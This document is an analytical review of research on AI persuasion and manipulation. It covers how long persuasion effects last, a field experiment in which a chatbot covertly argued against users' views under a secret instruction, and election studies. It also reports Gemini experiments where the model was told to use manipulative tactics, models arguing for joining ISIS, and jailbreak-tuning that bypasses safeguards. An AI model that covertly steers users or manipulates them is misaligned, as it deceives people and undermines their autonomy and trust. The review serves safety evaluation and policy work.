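Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the first of their three political experiments again after one month. GPT-4o's effect had shrunk to 36% of its original size on the ten issues in the first round of conversations, and to 42% on the much wider set in the second round.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues also invited back everyone from their comparison of AI with expert humans. Of those who had discussed politics, 2,782 rated the same policies again. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points (pp) to 1.9 pp (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which was indistinguishable from zero.

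| | Conversation study | Comparison with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the follow-up | One month | Typically ten months, or five for the canvasser study |
| Models | GPT-4o | Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 |
| Instructions | One of eight strategies | Information strategy |
| AI's effect at first | About 9 pp | 12.9 pp |
| AI's effect at the follow-up | Roughly 3 to 4 pp | 1.9 pp |
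| Share left | 36–42% | 14% |

The longer wait is the obvious reason for the lower share in the second study, but the effect cannot have kept fading at the pace of the first month. If 40% remained after each month, only 1% would be left after five months, or about 0.1 pp of the original 12.9. The measured 1.9 pp is well above that, and so is the bottom of its interval. Perhaps most people return to their old opinion within weeks, while a few change their minds permanently. The models, instructions and issues also differed between the studies, so the two results do not show how a single effect changed over time.

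The persistence of some of the effect helps rule out the explanation that participants had merely told the researchers what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that such participants would have little reason to do so again ten months later. This argument applies only to the 1.9 points that lasted, and some of the other 11 points may have come from participants trying to please the researchers.

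Hackenburg and colleagues saw no sign that AI's effects fade faster than those of human persuaders, as one might expect given that AI's long, rapid messages leave people little time to argue back. AI kept 14% of its effect and the humans kept 5%, although the human figure is too uncertain to show that AI's influence lasts longer. AI's lead over the humans shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5. Neither follow-up shows whether more capable models have longer-lasting effects, because one covered only GPT-4o and the other combined all six models.

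Shorter follow-ups give mixed results. *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's account of its tests on that model, describes an experiment with over 3,800 Americans who listened to political audio clips or talked to the model by voice. A week later, the effect on their hypothetical party preferences was close to zero. OpenAI played them clips supporting the other side only after the follow-up survey, so those clips cannot explain why the effect faded. Party preference is probably harder to shift than a view on a single policy, such as bus fares.

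Other effects lasted better. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports that people who had talked to a model with a particular moral outlook still leaned towards that outlook two weeks later. The lean had partly faded among those whose model argued from moral duties, but not measurably among those whose model argued from consequences. With only about 60 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed some fading. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment with 400 participants in which people who talked to an AI rated themselves more willing to admit they might be wrong than a control group did. The gain was the same size after 14 days. However, participants were rating themselves, and the result may not apply to political opinions, because people often hear arguments against their views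 on taxes or immigration but rarely hear arguments against humility.

A short-lived effect still matters when the decision comes straight afterwards. A shopper or a donor acts on the spot, and a campaign can time its messages for the last days before a vote. To change what people think over years, a persuader would have to keep renewing the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future research whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or increase it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* calls for similar research, noting that most studies test a single encounter and so cannot detect whether people get used to a persuader.

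### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A company that wanted to influence its users would presumably be subtler. Velez and colleagues tested what subtle influence could achieve, using an assistant with which people discussed topics they chose themselves.

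The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and built a chatbot platform similar to commercial ones, with web search, voice and file uploads. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2, with Claude Sonnet 5 as an option. People who used another chatbot could import their preferences from it. After four weeks of getting used to the platform, 3,160 people entered the eight-week experiment, which ran from early August to late September 2026. They earned $4 for each week of the experiment in which they held at least ten conversations.

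The topic was universal basic income, a regular government payment to every person without conditions. Velez and colleagues chose it because few Americans have firm views about it and because it fits naturally into conversations about work and money. They randomly divided the participants into three groups:

- 1,422 people used an assistant with a secret instruction to argue against their existing view of basic income. It could do so only when a conversation already touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes or automation, at most once per conversation, and in one or two sentences.
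- 1,106 people used the same assistant without the instruction.
- 632 people also used the ordinary assistant, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

In the final survey, everyone answered three questions about basic income before and after a chat. The first two groups chatted about autumn.

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
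|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Votes on a hypothetical ballot | 1 pp (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 pp (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert effect only just reached statistical significance, in a one-sided test planned in advance. The open conversation was about ten times as effective. Because both were tested on people from the same pool, this comparison is much better than one between separate studies.

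### Rare exposure or weak persuasion?

The covert assistant could have failed because people rarely encountered its arguments, or because the arguments had little effect on those who did. Velez and colleagues collected enough data to distinguish between these explanations.

Exposure was rare. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the topic, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the platform's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page, for all three groups. This raised the share to 60%, but the rest never encountered it. The assistant brought up basic income in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, or roughly two per person in eight weeks.

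The secret instruction raised the share of people who encountered at least one argument for the intended side by 51 percentage points. Velez and colleagues divided the average effect by this increase to estimate the effect on people who did encounter an argument. Assuming the instruction had no effect on anyone else, the result is 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations (SD). Their exact figure is 0.068 (interval 0.000 to 0.136).

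Rare exposure therefore explains about a factor of two in the gap. The open conversation was still about five times as effective as covert argument was among people who encountered it (0.36 ÷ 0.068 = 5.3), so most of the gap comes from weaker persuasion. The interval is wide, and the true ratio could be below three.

The covert effect was probably weak partly because little was said about basic income. Sentences naming it totalled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 per open one. That leaves little room for the many facts that seem to make models persuasive, or for answering objections.

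Timing may also explain some of the tenfold gap. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but often measured the effect of covert arguments days or weeks after people had read them. Among people who'd had an opening for the topic in the 24 hours before the final survey, the covert effect after adjusting for exposure was 0.14 SD, twice the overall figure. This comparison is only suggestive, because these people may differ from the rest in other ways, but it fits how the effects of open conversations fade. If the 0.36 SD effect faded as fast as GPT-4o's did in the earlier political experiments, about 0.14 SD would remain after a month.

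Velez and colleagues found no sign that repetition strengthened the effect. They used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the assistant the most chances to persuade them. The top third had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the bottom third had 0.78, but the effect was no larger in the top third. Weekly surveys also showed no build-up over time. With effects this small and so few mentions per person, the experiment could have missed a modest build-up.

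The models themselves were persuasive. In a separate test with 1,000 people, a single conversation about basic income moved opinions by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude. A covert instruction also had more effect when people had to discuss the subject. During the four introductory weeks, the researchers paid participants to talk to the assistant about social media and, in half of the cases, secretly told it to present social media positively. That moved opinions by 0.168 SD, and 0.101 SD remained three weeks later.

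#### What the experiment leaves open

Several features of the design probably made covert persuasion easier than it would be in practice. People's views on the issue are easy to change, the participants had a financial reason to keep chatting, and the researchers added prompts to steer the conversations towards economics. Views on abortion would be harder to change, and there would be fewer chances to discuss it. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations on the platform and immigration in 0.3%, compared with 4.5% for everyday questions about money and work.

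Other features of the experiment may have made the assistant less persuasive than a determined company's would be. The instruction was restrained, and the researchers did not train the model to persuade. Participants had used the assistant for only a month, and the consent form warned them that they might see persuasive information. The experiment also tested just one issue. A company could try to tilt answers on many subjects in the same political direction, which would give it far more chances to influence users. Velez and colleagues planned to survey participants again four weeks later to see how long the effects lasted, but they dropped the survey because the covert effect was so small.

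A pushier assistant would be more likely to be discovered. Even with two mentions in eight weeks, people in the covert group were slightly more inclined to think the assistant was biased and trying to persuade them, by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they trusted it as much as the control group did and used it about as often. Velez and colleagues add that covert persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's answers, so outside auditors could look for it by repeatedly asking the chatbot the same questions and watching for changes.

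A chatbot has its best chance to persuade users about politics when they raise the subject themselves, which is uncommon. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, a few weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01%, or some 25 conversations, asked for a recommendation on how to vote. Politics and social issues in the broadest sense made up 5.75%. At the 0.51% rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss elections or voting about once every 20 weeks.

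### Voters and advertisements

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether models could change people's preferences in real elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans each exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The team ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

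Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, estimate the effect in the United States at about 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. People who opposed the candidate moved more than existing supporters. About a third of the effect remained a month later. The models were more persuasive when they discussed policy than when they discussed personality, and supplying facts was again one of the best predictors of success. Models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, according to Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025).

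These effects are much smaller than the roughly 9 points in the British policy experiments. Most voters had formed their opinions of Trump years earlier, and three rounds of messages leave less room for argument than seven. In another experiment by the same team, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect exceeded 10 points. Voters' familiarity with the question seems to matter a great deal, which suggests that models will have more influence over obscure ballot measures than over presidential elections.

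Vargiu and Nai compare the result with political advertising, which by a realistic estimate changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. The AI's effect appears several times as large, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because the advertising figure counts votes and the AI figure measures movement along a preference scale. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them and had agreed to listen, whereas most people who see an advertisement are waiting for other content. When the benchmarking study described earlier tested both on paid participants, the AI's effect on support for lower tuition fees was only about one and a half times that of a campaign video.

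A 2-to-3-point effect that shrinks to a third of its size after a month is then 0.7 to 1 point. The effects of advertisements fade too, so this decline is not a reason to think that language models and advertisements are equally persuasive. But a campaign could not make a large gain months before polling day and expect to keep it.

Simon reports an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. The saving is modest given that language models generate text almost for free, presumably because finding people willing to listen remains expensive.

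### Campaign chatbots and influence operations

Political campaigns have begun to try AI persuasion. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects evidence from the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements but did not consider them very effective. A few also used chatbots to canvass voters by text message, which is the use that most resembles the experiments.

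One of these campaigns reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to the chatbot. Of those who replied, 10 to 20% stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. If the chatbot moved everyone who replied by 12.9 points, as AI did in the comparison with experts, the average movement among all the voters targeted would be about 0.2 points. If it moved them by the 3 points that Lin and colleagues found for presidential candidates, the average would be about 0.05 points.

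Only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk about politics with an AI, according to 虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a *Science* news feature. This rate is even lower than the campaign's response rate, and both are second-hand numbers from single cases. Both are also far below the rate in the survey experiments, where nearly everyone listened because the researchers paid them.

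Covert influence operations have also reached few people, as far as anyone has measured. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on operations in Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. Its first report rated five operations on a six-point scale of how far they spread, and none scored above 2. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. More recently, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chip maker Nvidia should be free to sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that the accounts changed any minds, but nobody has measured their effect.

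Operations of this kind mostly broadcast short posts, which experiments have found less persuasive than conversation, but they may be shifting towards conversation. In their paper on expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports from 2026 that both campaigns and covert operations now use AI to hold text conversations with the public. The reports do not measure how many opinions these conversations have changed.

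### Is real-world persuasion missing?

Tadepalli accepts the laboratory results but asks why similar effects aren't visible outside experiments. Every campaign and intelligence agency can use these models, so if the models persuade better than champion debaters, someone should be winning with them. The midterms offered a test, because Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising. If the advertising had worked, Republicans should have gained late support that the polls partly missed. Instead, they lost heavily, and in key races the polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points.

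His explanation is that experiments remove the hardest part of persuasion. Participants volunteer their attention, probably hold their views loosely, and treat the AI as a trustworthy source. Outside experiments, a canvasser first has to get people to listen, and a model's skill at arguing makes little difference if nobody reads past its first message.

The field experiment supports this explanation, but the election results add little support. Most of the AI spending went on advertisements, so it tested a cheaper way of making videos rather than the conversations that are persuasive in experiments. The Republicans might also have lost by more without the advertisements, and the last polls would already reflect any persuasion that happened before them. Most importantly, by the arithmetic above, the likely effect of a texting campaign is a small fraction of a point, which is too small to detect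 when the polling error is four points.

The evidence from influence operations is weak in a different way, because OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and a successful one may be good at avoiding notice. A low score for reach also doesn't measure the effect on the few people an operation does reach. Still, if AI had made such operations powerful in general, it would be odd for all of the first five to fail.

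In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) stresses that nobody can measure persuasion well. Experiments lag behind the newest models, and ethical rules stop researchers from testing the methods a malicious persuader would use. Linch's example is GPT-4o. Contractors for OpenAI rated its arguments on topics from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView at about the 78th percentile of human writers. In the University of Zurich's covert experiment on the forum itself, the AI accounts reached the 98th. On this view, controlled tests may understate what models can do when they are free to lie about who they are.

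The two percentiles measure different things, because the contractors judged quality, while the forum's deltas came from people who had invited a debate. The comparison shows that a test can miss some of a model's success, but it doesn't show how the model would do with people who had not invited a debate. Linch also gives more weight to the weak signs of influence in the world than to the experiments. Linch places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional, counting skills such as building relationships and shaping public debate as well as argument.

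Another reply, which does not depend on hidden effects, is that adoption has been slow. Only a few campaigns tried text-message chatbots in 2026, and the technology was new to them. Velez and colleagues expect opportunities for persuasion to grow as people consult chatbots about more of their daily lives, including elections. Tadepalli's doorstep problem does not arise when the user has already opened the assistant. But that was also true in the covert experiment, and most of the persuasive effect still did not appear. For wider use to increase persuasion, it would have to bring more long conversations about contested subjects, not just more requests for recipes and spreadsheets.

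The lack of evidence is therefore a strong reason to doubt that AI persuasion has already moved elections by several points. But we can't tell from it whether the effect is a tenth of a point or zero, and we can learn little from it about how persuasive the models would be if people chose to argue with them. To find out whether low adoption is limiting the effect, researchers would have to count such conversations every year. Anthropic's figures from September 2026 are a starting point, though they cover only one chatbot in one country over one week.

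## Which evaluations track manipulation credibly?

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs a way to test its persuasiveness beforehand. The test's score should rise when the model becomes better at influencing people, not when only the test has changed. The experiments described so far suggest seven requirements for such a test.

1. The test uses human participants, because a model that convinces another model may not convince a person.
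2. Researchers repeat one protocol across model generations. A different audience or control group can shift the result by as much as a new model does.
3. The test includes strong elicitation, which means a serious attempt to bring out the model's best performance. A change of instructions took GPT-5 from first place to last among four models.
4. There is a human baseline, so that readers can compare the model with people attempting the same task.
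5. The test measures behaviour as well as opinion, since the strategies that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures.
6. Refusals are separate from failures, so that a model trained to decline does not look like a weak persuader.
7. The developer publishes a threshold in advance and says what it will do if a model crosses it.

None of the evaluations below meets all seven criteria. Tests with human participants come closest, but they are slow and expensive, and most developers have relied on cheaper substitutes.

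### Google DeepMind's capability level

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's set of rules for detecting dangerous abilities. The framework uses critical capability levels, which are ability thresholds beyond which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. A model reaches the level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably lead to additional severe harm compared with a world without generative AI.

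The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still labels this level exploratory. It does not quantify "substantially", so outsiders cannot tell from it how many people a model would have to sway, or by how much.

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each critical level. If a model stays under the threshold, the company assumes that no model developed before the next round of tests will reach the critical level. If a model crosses it, the company analyses the risk and draws up a response, usually safeguards. The company may also respond by revising the threshold if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant. This is reasonable in a new field, but it makes the threshold a weaker commitment than a fixed one would be.

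### Nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro's ability to manipulate people, with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The experiments in each country covered public policy, investment and health.

About a third of the participants read one-sided information cards. The others had at least five exchanges with a model that had a hidden goal, such as steering them towards a risky fund. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics with half of these people. With the other half, it had only the goal and an instruction not to deceive or invent anything.

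Afterwards, participants could act on their views. In the policy experiments, they could sign an anonymous petition and donate part of a bonus of about £3. In the investment experiments, they divided an imaginary £1,000 between two funds, then decided whether to consult an adviser and whether to stake a real bonus of about £1 on their plan. In the health experiments, they chose between two food supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a trial. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, as the researchers explained at the end.

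The table gives percentages calculated from the participant counts. Each cell lists the figures for the cards, the model given only a goal, and the model told to manipulate, in that order.

| Outcome | Public policy | Investment | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents who switched to the promoted side | 31 → 46 → 49 | 35 → 62 → 65 | 46 → 41 → 55 |
| Others who moved at least halfway to full agreement | 47 → 55 → 56 | 17 → 42 → 49 | 58 → 50 → 59 |
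| Signed the petition or asked for advice | 34 → 39 → 40 | 17 → 19 → 20 | 20 → 21 → 21 |
| Gave up or staked money | 12 → 15 → 15 | 52 → 60 → 62 | 10 → 10 → 11 |

The model had its largest effects on investment choices. Akbulut and colleagues report that, among participants who were not initially opposed, those who talked to the model told to manipulate had 4.76 times the odds of moving at least halfway to full agreement, compared with those who read the cards (interval 3.65 to 6.21). Effects on behaviour were smaller. The model significantly increased petition signatures and got more people to stake money on an investment plan, but its effect on donations was not significant, and it changed neither kind of behaviour in the health experiments.

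These behavioural results are hard to interpret. People saw only petitions that matched their final opinion, and a signature counted only if the petition supported the side the model had promoted. A model that changed more minds would therefore collect more signatures even if it did nothing to prompt action. If everyone who started undecided or on the promoted side ended up on that side, then about 49% of the card readers on that side signed, compared with 52% of those who had talked to the model told to manipulate. By this rough calculation, changed opinions account for most of the gain in signatures. In the investment experiments, people staked the bonus on whatever plan they had chosen, so the increase may show that talking to the model made them more confident, whichever fund they preferred.

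The weak results on health may reflect the model's compliance more than its ability. When it had only a goal, participants rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5 on health and 4.3 on policy, and they found it more repetitive on health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that built-in safeguards on health topics may have made the model dull. If so, someone who removed the safeguards might get a much larger effect. The model also looked worse by comparison because the health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from other users.

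Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results from one subject area or country may not apply to another. Their evidence is good for subject areas but weaker for countries, because the country comparisons combined people who had talked to the model with people who had read the cards. Indian participants differed from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, but that could reflect how they respond to one-sided material or to requests in general, rather than how manipulative the model was in India.

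### More manipulation, but not much more success

Akbulut and colleagues also measured propensity by having a language model check every reply in the policy experiments for eight manipulative tactics. Gemini 3 Pro used at least one of them in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate and in 8.8% when given only a goal. Yet none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two conditions. When the model was told to manipulate, 49% of opponents switched sides, compared with 46% when it had only a goal.

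The margin of error on that difference is about 6 points either way, so the tactics may have helped somewhat. In the other experiments, the instruction to manipulate did make a significant difference to three outcomes, one on investment and two on health. But the researchers did not count tactics in those experiments, because they had validated their automated judge only on policy conversations.

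People were less likely to be persuaded when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it disparaged a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. A model may also appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped a little.

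How often a model uses manipulative tactics (its propensity) is therefore a poor measure of how well it changes minds (its efficacy). Training a model to stop appealing to fear would reduce the harm from the process of manipulation, but could leave the model just as able to change minds.

### What the Gemini reports show over time

Google DeepMind now runs a version of this test before major releases. The company recruited 610 people in the United Kingdom for its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025); 421 talked to a model and 189 read cards. Both Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, beat the cards on most measures. The two models did not differ significantly, and the results did not come near the alert threshold.

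This is one of the few times a developer has given successive models the same manipulation test with human participants, but the sample was too small to detect the progress one would expect. If the 421 people were split evenly between the two models, each belief measure would cover only about 100 people per model, since opponents and supporters are counted separately. The margin of error on a difference between the models would then be around 14 percentage points, whereas the gains between generations in the political experiments described earlier were mostly under 5 points.

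Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when told to and when only asked to help someone decide. Google DeepMind saw no evidence that this made it more effective. The automated count measures how often a model uses these tactics and the human test measures their effect, so an evaluator with only the count would have reported a rise in manipulation between generations, while one with only the human test would have reported no change.

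Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 compared with the cards, the same as for the previous release, Gemini 3 Pro. If 30% of card readers switched sides, an odds ratio of 3.6 would mean that 61% of the people who talked to the model did. Between the two releases, the score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, rose from 31.1% to 77.1%, which suggests that large gains in reasoning don't necessarily produce a visible gain on this measure.

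A maximum is a crude way to track a trend, however, because it comes from whichever outcome scored highest and so depends heavily on chance and on how persuasive the cards were. For Gemini 3 Pro alone, the release test gave a maximum of 3.6, whereas the larger study by Akbulut and colleagues gave 2.1 for policy and 4.8 for investment.

By October 2026, Google DeepMind had expanded its chapter on manipulation from about three pages for Gemini 3 Pro to about 14 in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The longer chapter covers elicitation and independent external testing.

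In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) announced the company's public release of all the materials needed to run the study. This may be the most useful step for outsiders, because other laboratories could now give the same test to models from several developers. King cautions that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world, and says the company plans to study audio, video and models that can take actions.

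### OpenAI's discontinued category

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 listed persuasion as one of four categories of dangerous ability to test for before release. A model counted as medium risk if its writing was about as persuasive as an average person's, and as high risk if it rivalled a "country-wide change agent". OpenAI said it would not release a model that remained above medium risk after safeguards. Few thresholds have been so explicit, though it is hard to say how anyone would test whether a model had reached the high-risk one.

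OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, describe three main tests from late 2024 and early 2025.

In ChangeMyView, models wrote replies to posts from the Reddit forum of that name, and human raters scored the persuasiveness of these and of forum users' replies. A model's percentile is the chance that a random reply it wrote scored higher than a random human one. GPT-3.5 scored at about the 38th percentile, GPT-4o at about the 78th, o3-mini at about the 82nd and o1 in the high 80s. Scores appear to rise clearly across generations, but they measure how persuasive the arguments seemed to raters, not whether they changed minds. Because the scale stops at 100, even a large improvement can add only a few points once a model outscores human replies nine times in ten.

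The other two tests replaced people with GPT-4o. In MakeMePay, the model being tested played a con artist and tried to get GPT-4o to hand over some of an imaginary $100. GPT-4.5 received a payment in 57% of conversations, the highest rate at the time, partly by asking for only two or three dollars. Another system, deep research, got a larger share of the money, so the ranking depended on whether one counted payments or dollars. In MakeMeSay, the model tried to get GPT-4o to say a secret word without detecting that this was the aim. GPT-4.5 succeeded in 72% of attempts.

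OpenAI ran such tests on its models before and after safety training, which helps to show whether a model is refusing to manipulate or is unable to. Its 2024 voice experiment on political opinions was a stronger test and included a human baseline. Conversations with the AI had about 65% of the effect of conversations with a person. OpenAI's later system cards relied on the cheaper tests.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories in its Preparedness Framework. The new version tracked only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

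Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told *Fortune* that the change was a mistake given the growing persuasive power of language models. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on technology policy, argued that persuasion could be especially dangerous for children and people in authoritarian states. However, a safety researcher told the magazine that terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with the problem, since it is hard to test for before release.

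OpenAI had a point about the kind of harm involved, since persuasion usually works slowly and leaves people time to respond. Google DeepMind gives a similar reason for recommending only moderate security for models that reach its manipulation level. But a ban on campaigning does not measure what a model can do. Regular tests with human participants might have detected the jump in persuasiveness between the two versions of GPT-4o. The second version came out weeks before OpenAI dropped the persuasion category.

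### Anthropic, xAI and the European code

Anthropic's 2024 comparison with amateur writers is still one of the cleaner tests of persuasiveness across model generations. However, it measured ratings of single messages, and no capability threshold depended on it. In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for weapons and automated AI research, but not for persuasion.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation as one of three dual-use capabilities that the company assesses, alongside cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction. It treats loss of control as a separate risk. Together these are the four risks that the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice tells developers to assess for their most capable models.

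The code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. It describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. Signatories agree to evaluate their models for this risk and to set their own criteria for how much of it is acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, and xAI has signed its safety chapter. OpenAI therefore agreed to assess manipulation under the European code a few months after dropping persuasion from its own framework.

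The code does not prescribe a particular experiment or numerical limit. One company can comply by running a study with thousands of participants and another by simulating conversations, so the public may be unable to compare the results. Akbulut and colleagues also see a problem with the code defining harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. Before release, a developer can observe what a model writes far more easily than the harm it will do.

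### Willingness to persuade on extreme topics

Some requests are too dangerous to test on people, so the Attempt to Persuade Eval by Kowal and colleagues measures only whether a model will try to persuade another model. In one example from *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote empathetic and coercive arguments for joining ISIS.

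Earlier research focused on whether models succeed at persuading people and largely overlooked whether they would agree to try. Willingness matters for a public chatbot because a persuasive model that always refuses gives a terrorist recruiter little help. However, testing willingness does not measure how many people the arguments would convince.

In August 2025, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and two Gemini models attempted persuasion almost every time on controversial and conspiratorial topics, but less often on unambiguously harmful ones, according to *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. In a later retest, newer GPT and Claude models had improved, while Gemini had got worse. A change in developer policy can therefore raise or lower the rate of attempts, regardless of any change in the models' ability to persuade.

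The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues only partly fit this pattern. GPT-5.2 mostly declined to promote a conspiracy theory and Gemini 3 Pro mostly agreed, as the retest would suggest, but Claude Opus 4.6 tried to promote one in 97% of conversations. Evidently, a model that refuses to recruit for terrorists may still spread a conspiracy theory, and a single propensity score would not show that difference.

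*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* reports that jailbreak-tuning, extra training that teaches a model to comply with harmful requests, may also bypass safeguards.

### Models as listeners and judges

A simulated listener is a language model that plays the person to be persuaded. The researcher gives it a character and sometimes an opinion, lets it talk to the model under test, and then asks what it believes or records what it does. Akbulut and colleagues ran simulated conversations alongside their human experiments. They made each listener either an expert or a novice and either trusting or resistant, and they told the trusting novice that it tended to accept the assistant's advice. With instructions like that, an estimate of how many people a model would persuade depends largely on how gullible the researcher made the listener. Akbulut and colleagues used these conversations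 only to count manipulative tactics.

Even for that purpose, the results differed from those with people.

| Condition | Replies with a manipulative tactic, human listeners | Replies with a manipulative tactic, simulated listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Told to manipulate | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Given only a goal | 8.8% | 22.3% |
| Asked to help the person decide | Not tested | 1.9% |

The order is the same in both columns, but the rates with simulated listeners are more than twice as high. Akbulut and colleagues attribute this to differences in how people and simulated participants converse. They could also use more adversarial instructions in the simulations than with people. Simulated listeners may therefore show which condition produces more manipulation but be misleading about how much.

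The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are better at persuading simulated listeners. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* found that larger models had an advantage on average, but not in mixed groups. OpenAI's tests suggest that persuasiveness increases across generations, since GPT-4.5 beat the company's earlier models at extracting payments and secret words. Human participants also found GPT-4.5 more persuasive than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This single match between simulated and human results is weak evidence that testing with simulated listeners works, especially as the March 2025 version of GPT-4o then did better than GPT-4.5 with people.

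Simulated listeners may be poor substitutes for people on political questions. Models seem to persuade people mainly by giving them a lot of relevant information, much of it presumably new to them, but a simulated listener has probably met most of those facts in training. It also does not get tired or lose interest, and it may tend to agree whatever the argument. Researchers could check this directly by running models already tested on people, such as the 17 in the conversation study, against simulated listeners and comparing the rankings.

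Automated judges raise a different problem because they must recognise manipulation that people disagree about. The judge used by Akbulut and colleagues agreed with expert labels on 94.8% of clear examples, but with human labels on only 57.3% of a harder set, made up of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. The human labels were not a reliable standard either. In a small sample, experts agreed with laypeople no more than chance would predict (−0.05, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and with the judge only slightly more (0.15).

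Borderline cases are common. A warning about a policy may be an appeal to fear or a fair description of the risk, depending on the facts, and a judge that sees only the conversation may lack those facts. Comparisons between models scored by the same judge are more trustworthy than the percentages themselves, but they can still mislead if a newer model uses the same tactic more subtly and the judge misses it.

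### The evaluations compared

The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, many of them run with the UK's AI Security Institute, are the most credible source on changes in efficacy. They had the largest samples and the strongest elicitation, and the later ones added expert human persuaders and real donations. But they were research projects with changing designs, and no release decision depended on them. Google DeepMind's test is used in such decisions and covers manipulation specifically, so it would be the better basis for regular monitoring if the company used larger samples and published a numerical threshold. The table compares each evaluation with the requirements. "Low risk" means the models had little reason to refuse the topics used.

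| Evaluation | Human participants | Same test across generations | Strong elicitation | Human baseline | Behaviour | Refusal kept apart | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's manipulation test | Yes | Yes | Partly | No, cards | Yes | No | In words |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes, up to experts | Yes | Low risk | No |
| *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks* | Yes | Partly | Partly | Campaign video | No | Low risk | No |
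| Anthropic, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Amateur writers | No | Low risk | No |
| OpenAI's ChangeMyView | As raters only | Until 2025 | Partly | Forum users | No | Low risk | In words, until 2025 |
| OpenAI's MakeMePay and MakeMeSay | No | Until 2025 | Partly | No | Simulated | Partly | In words, until 2025 |
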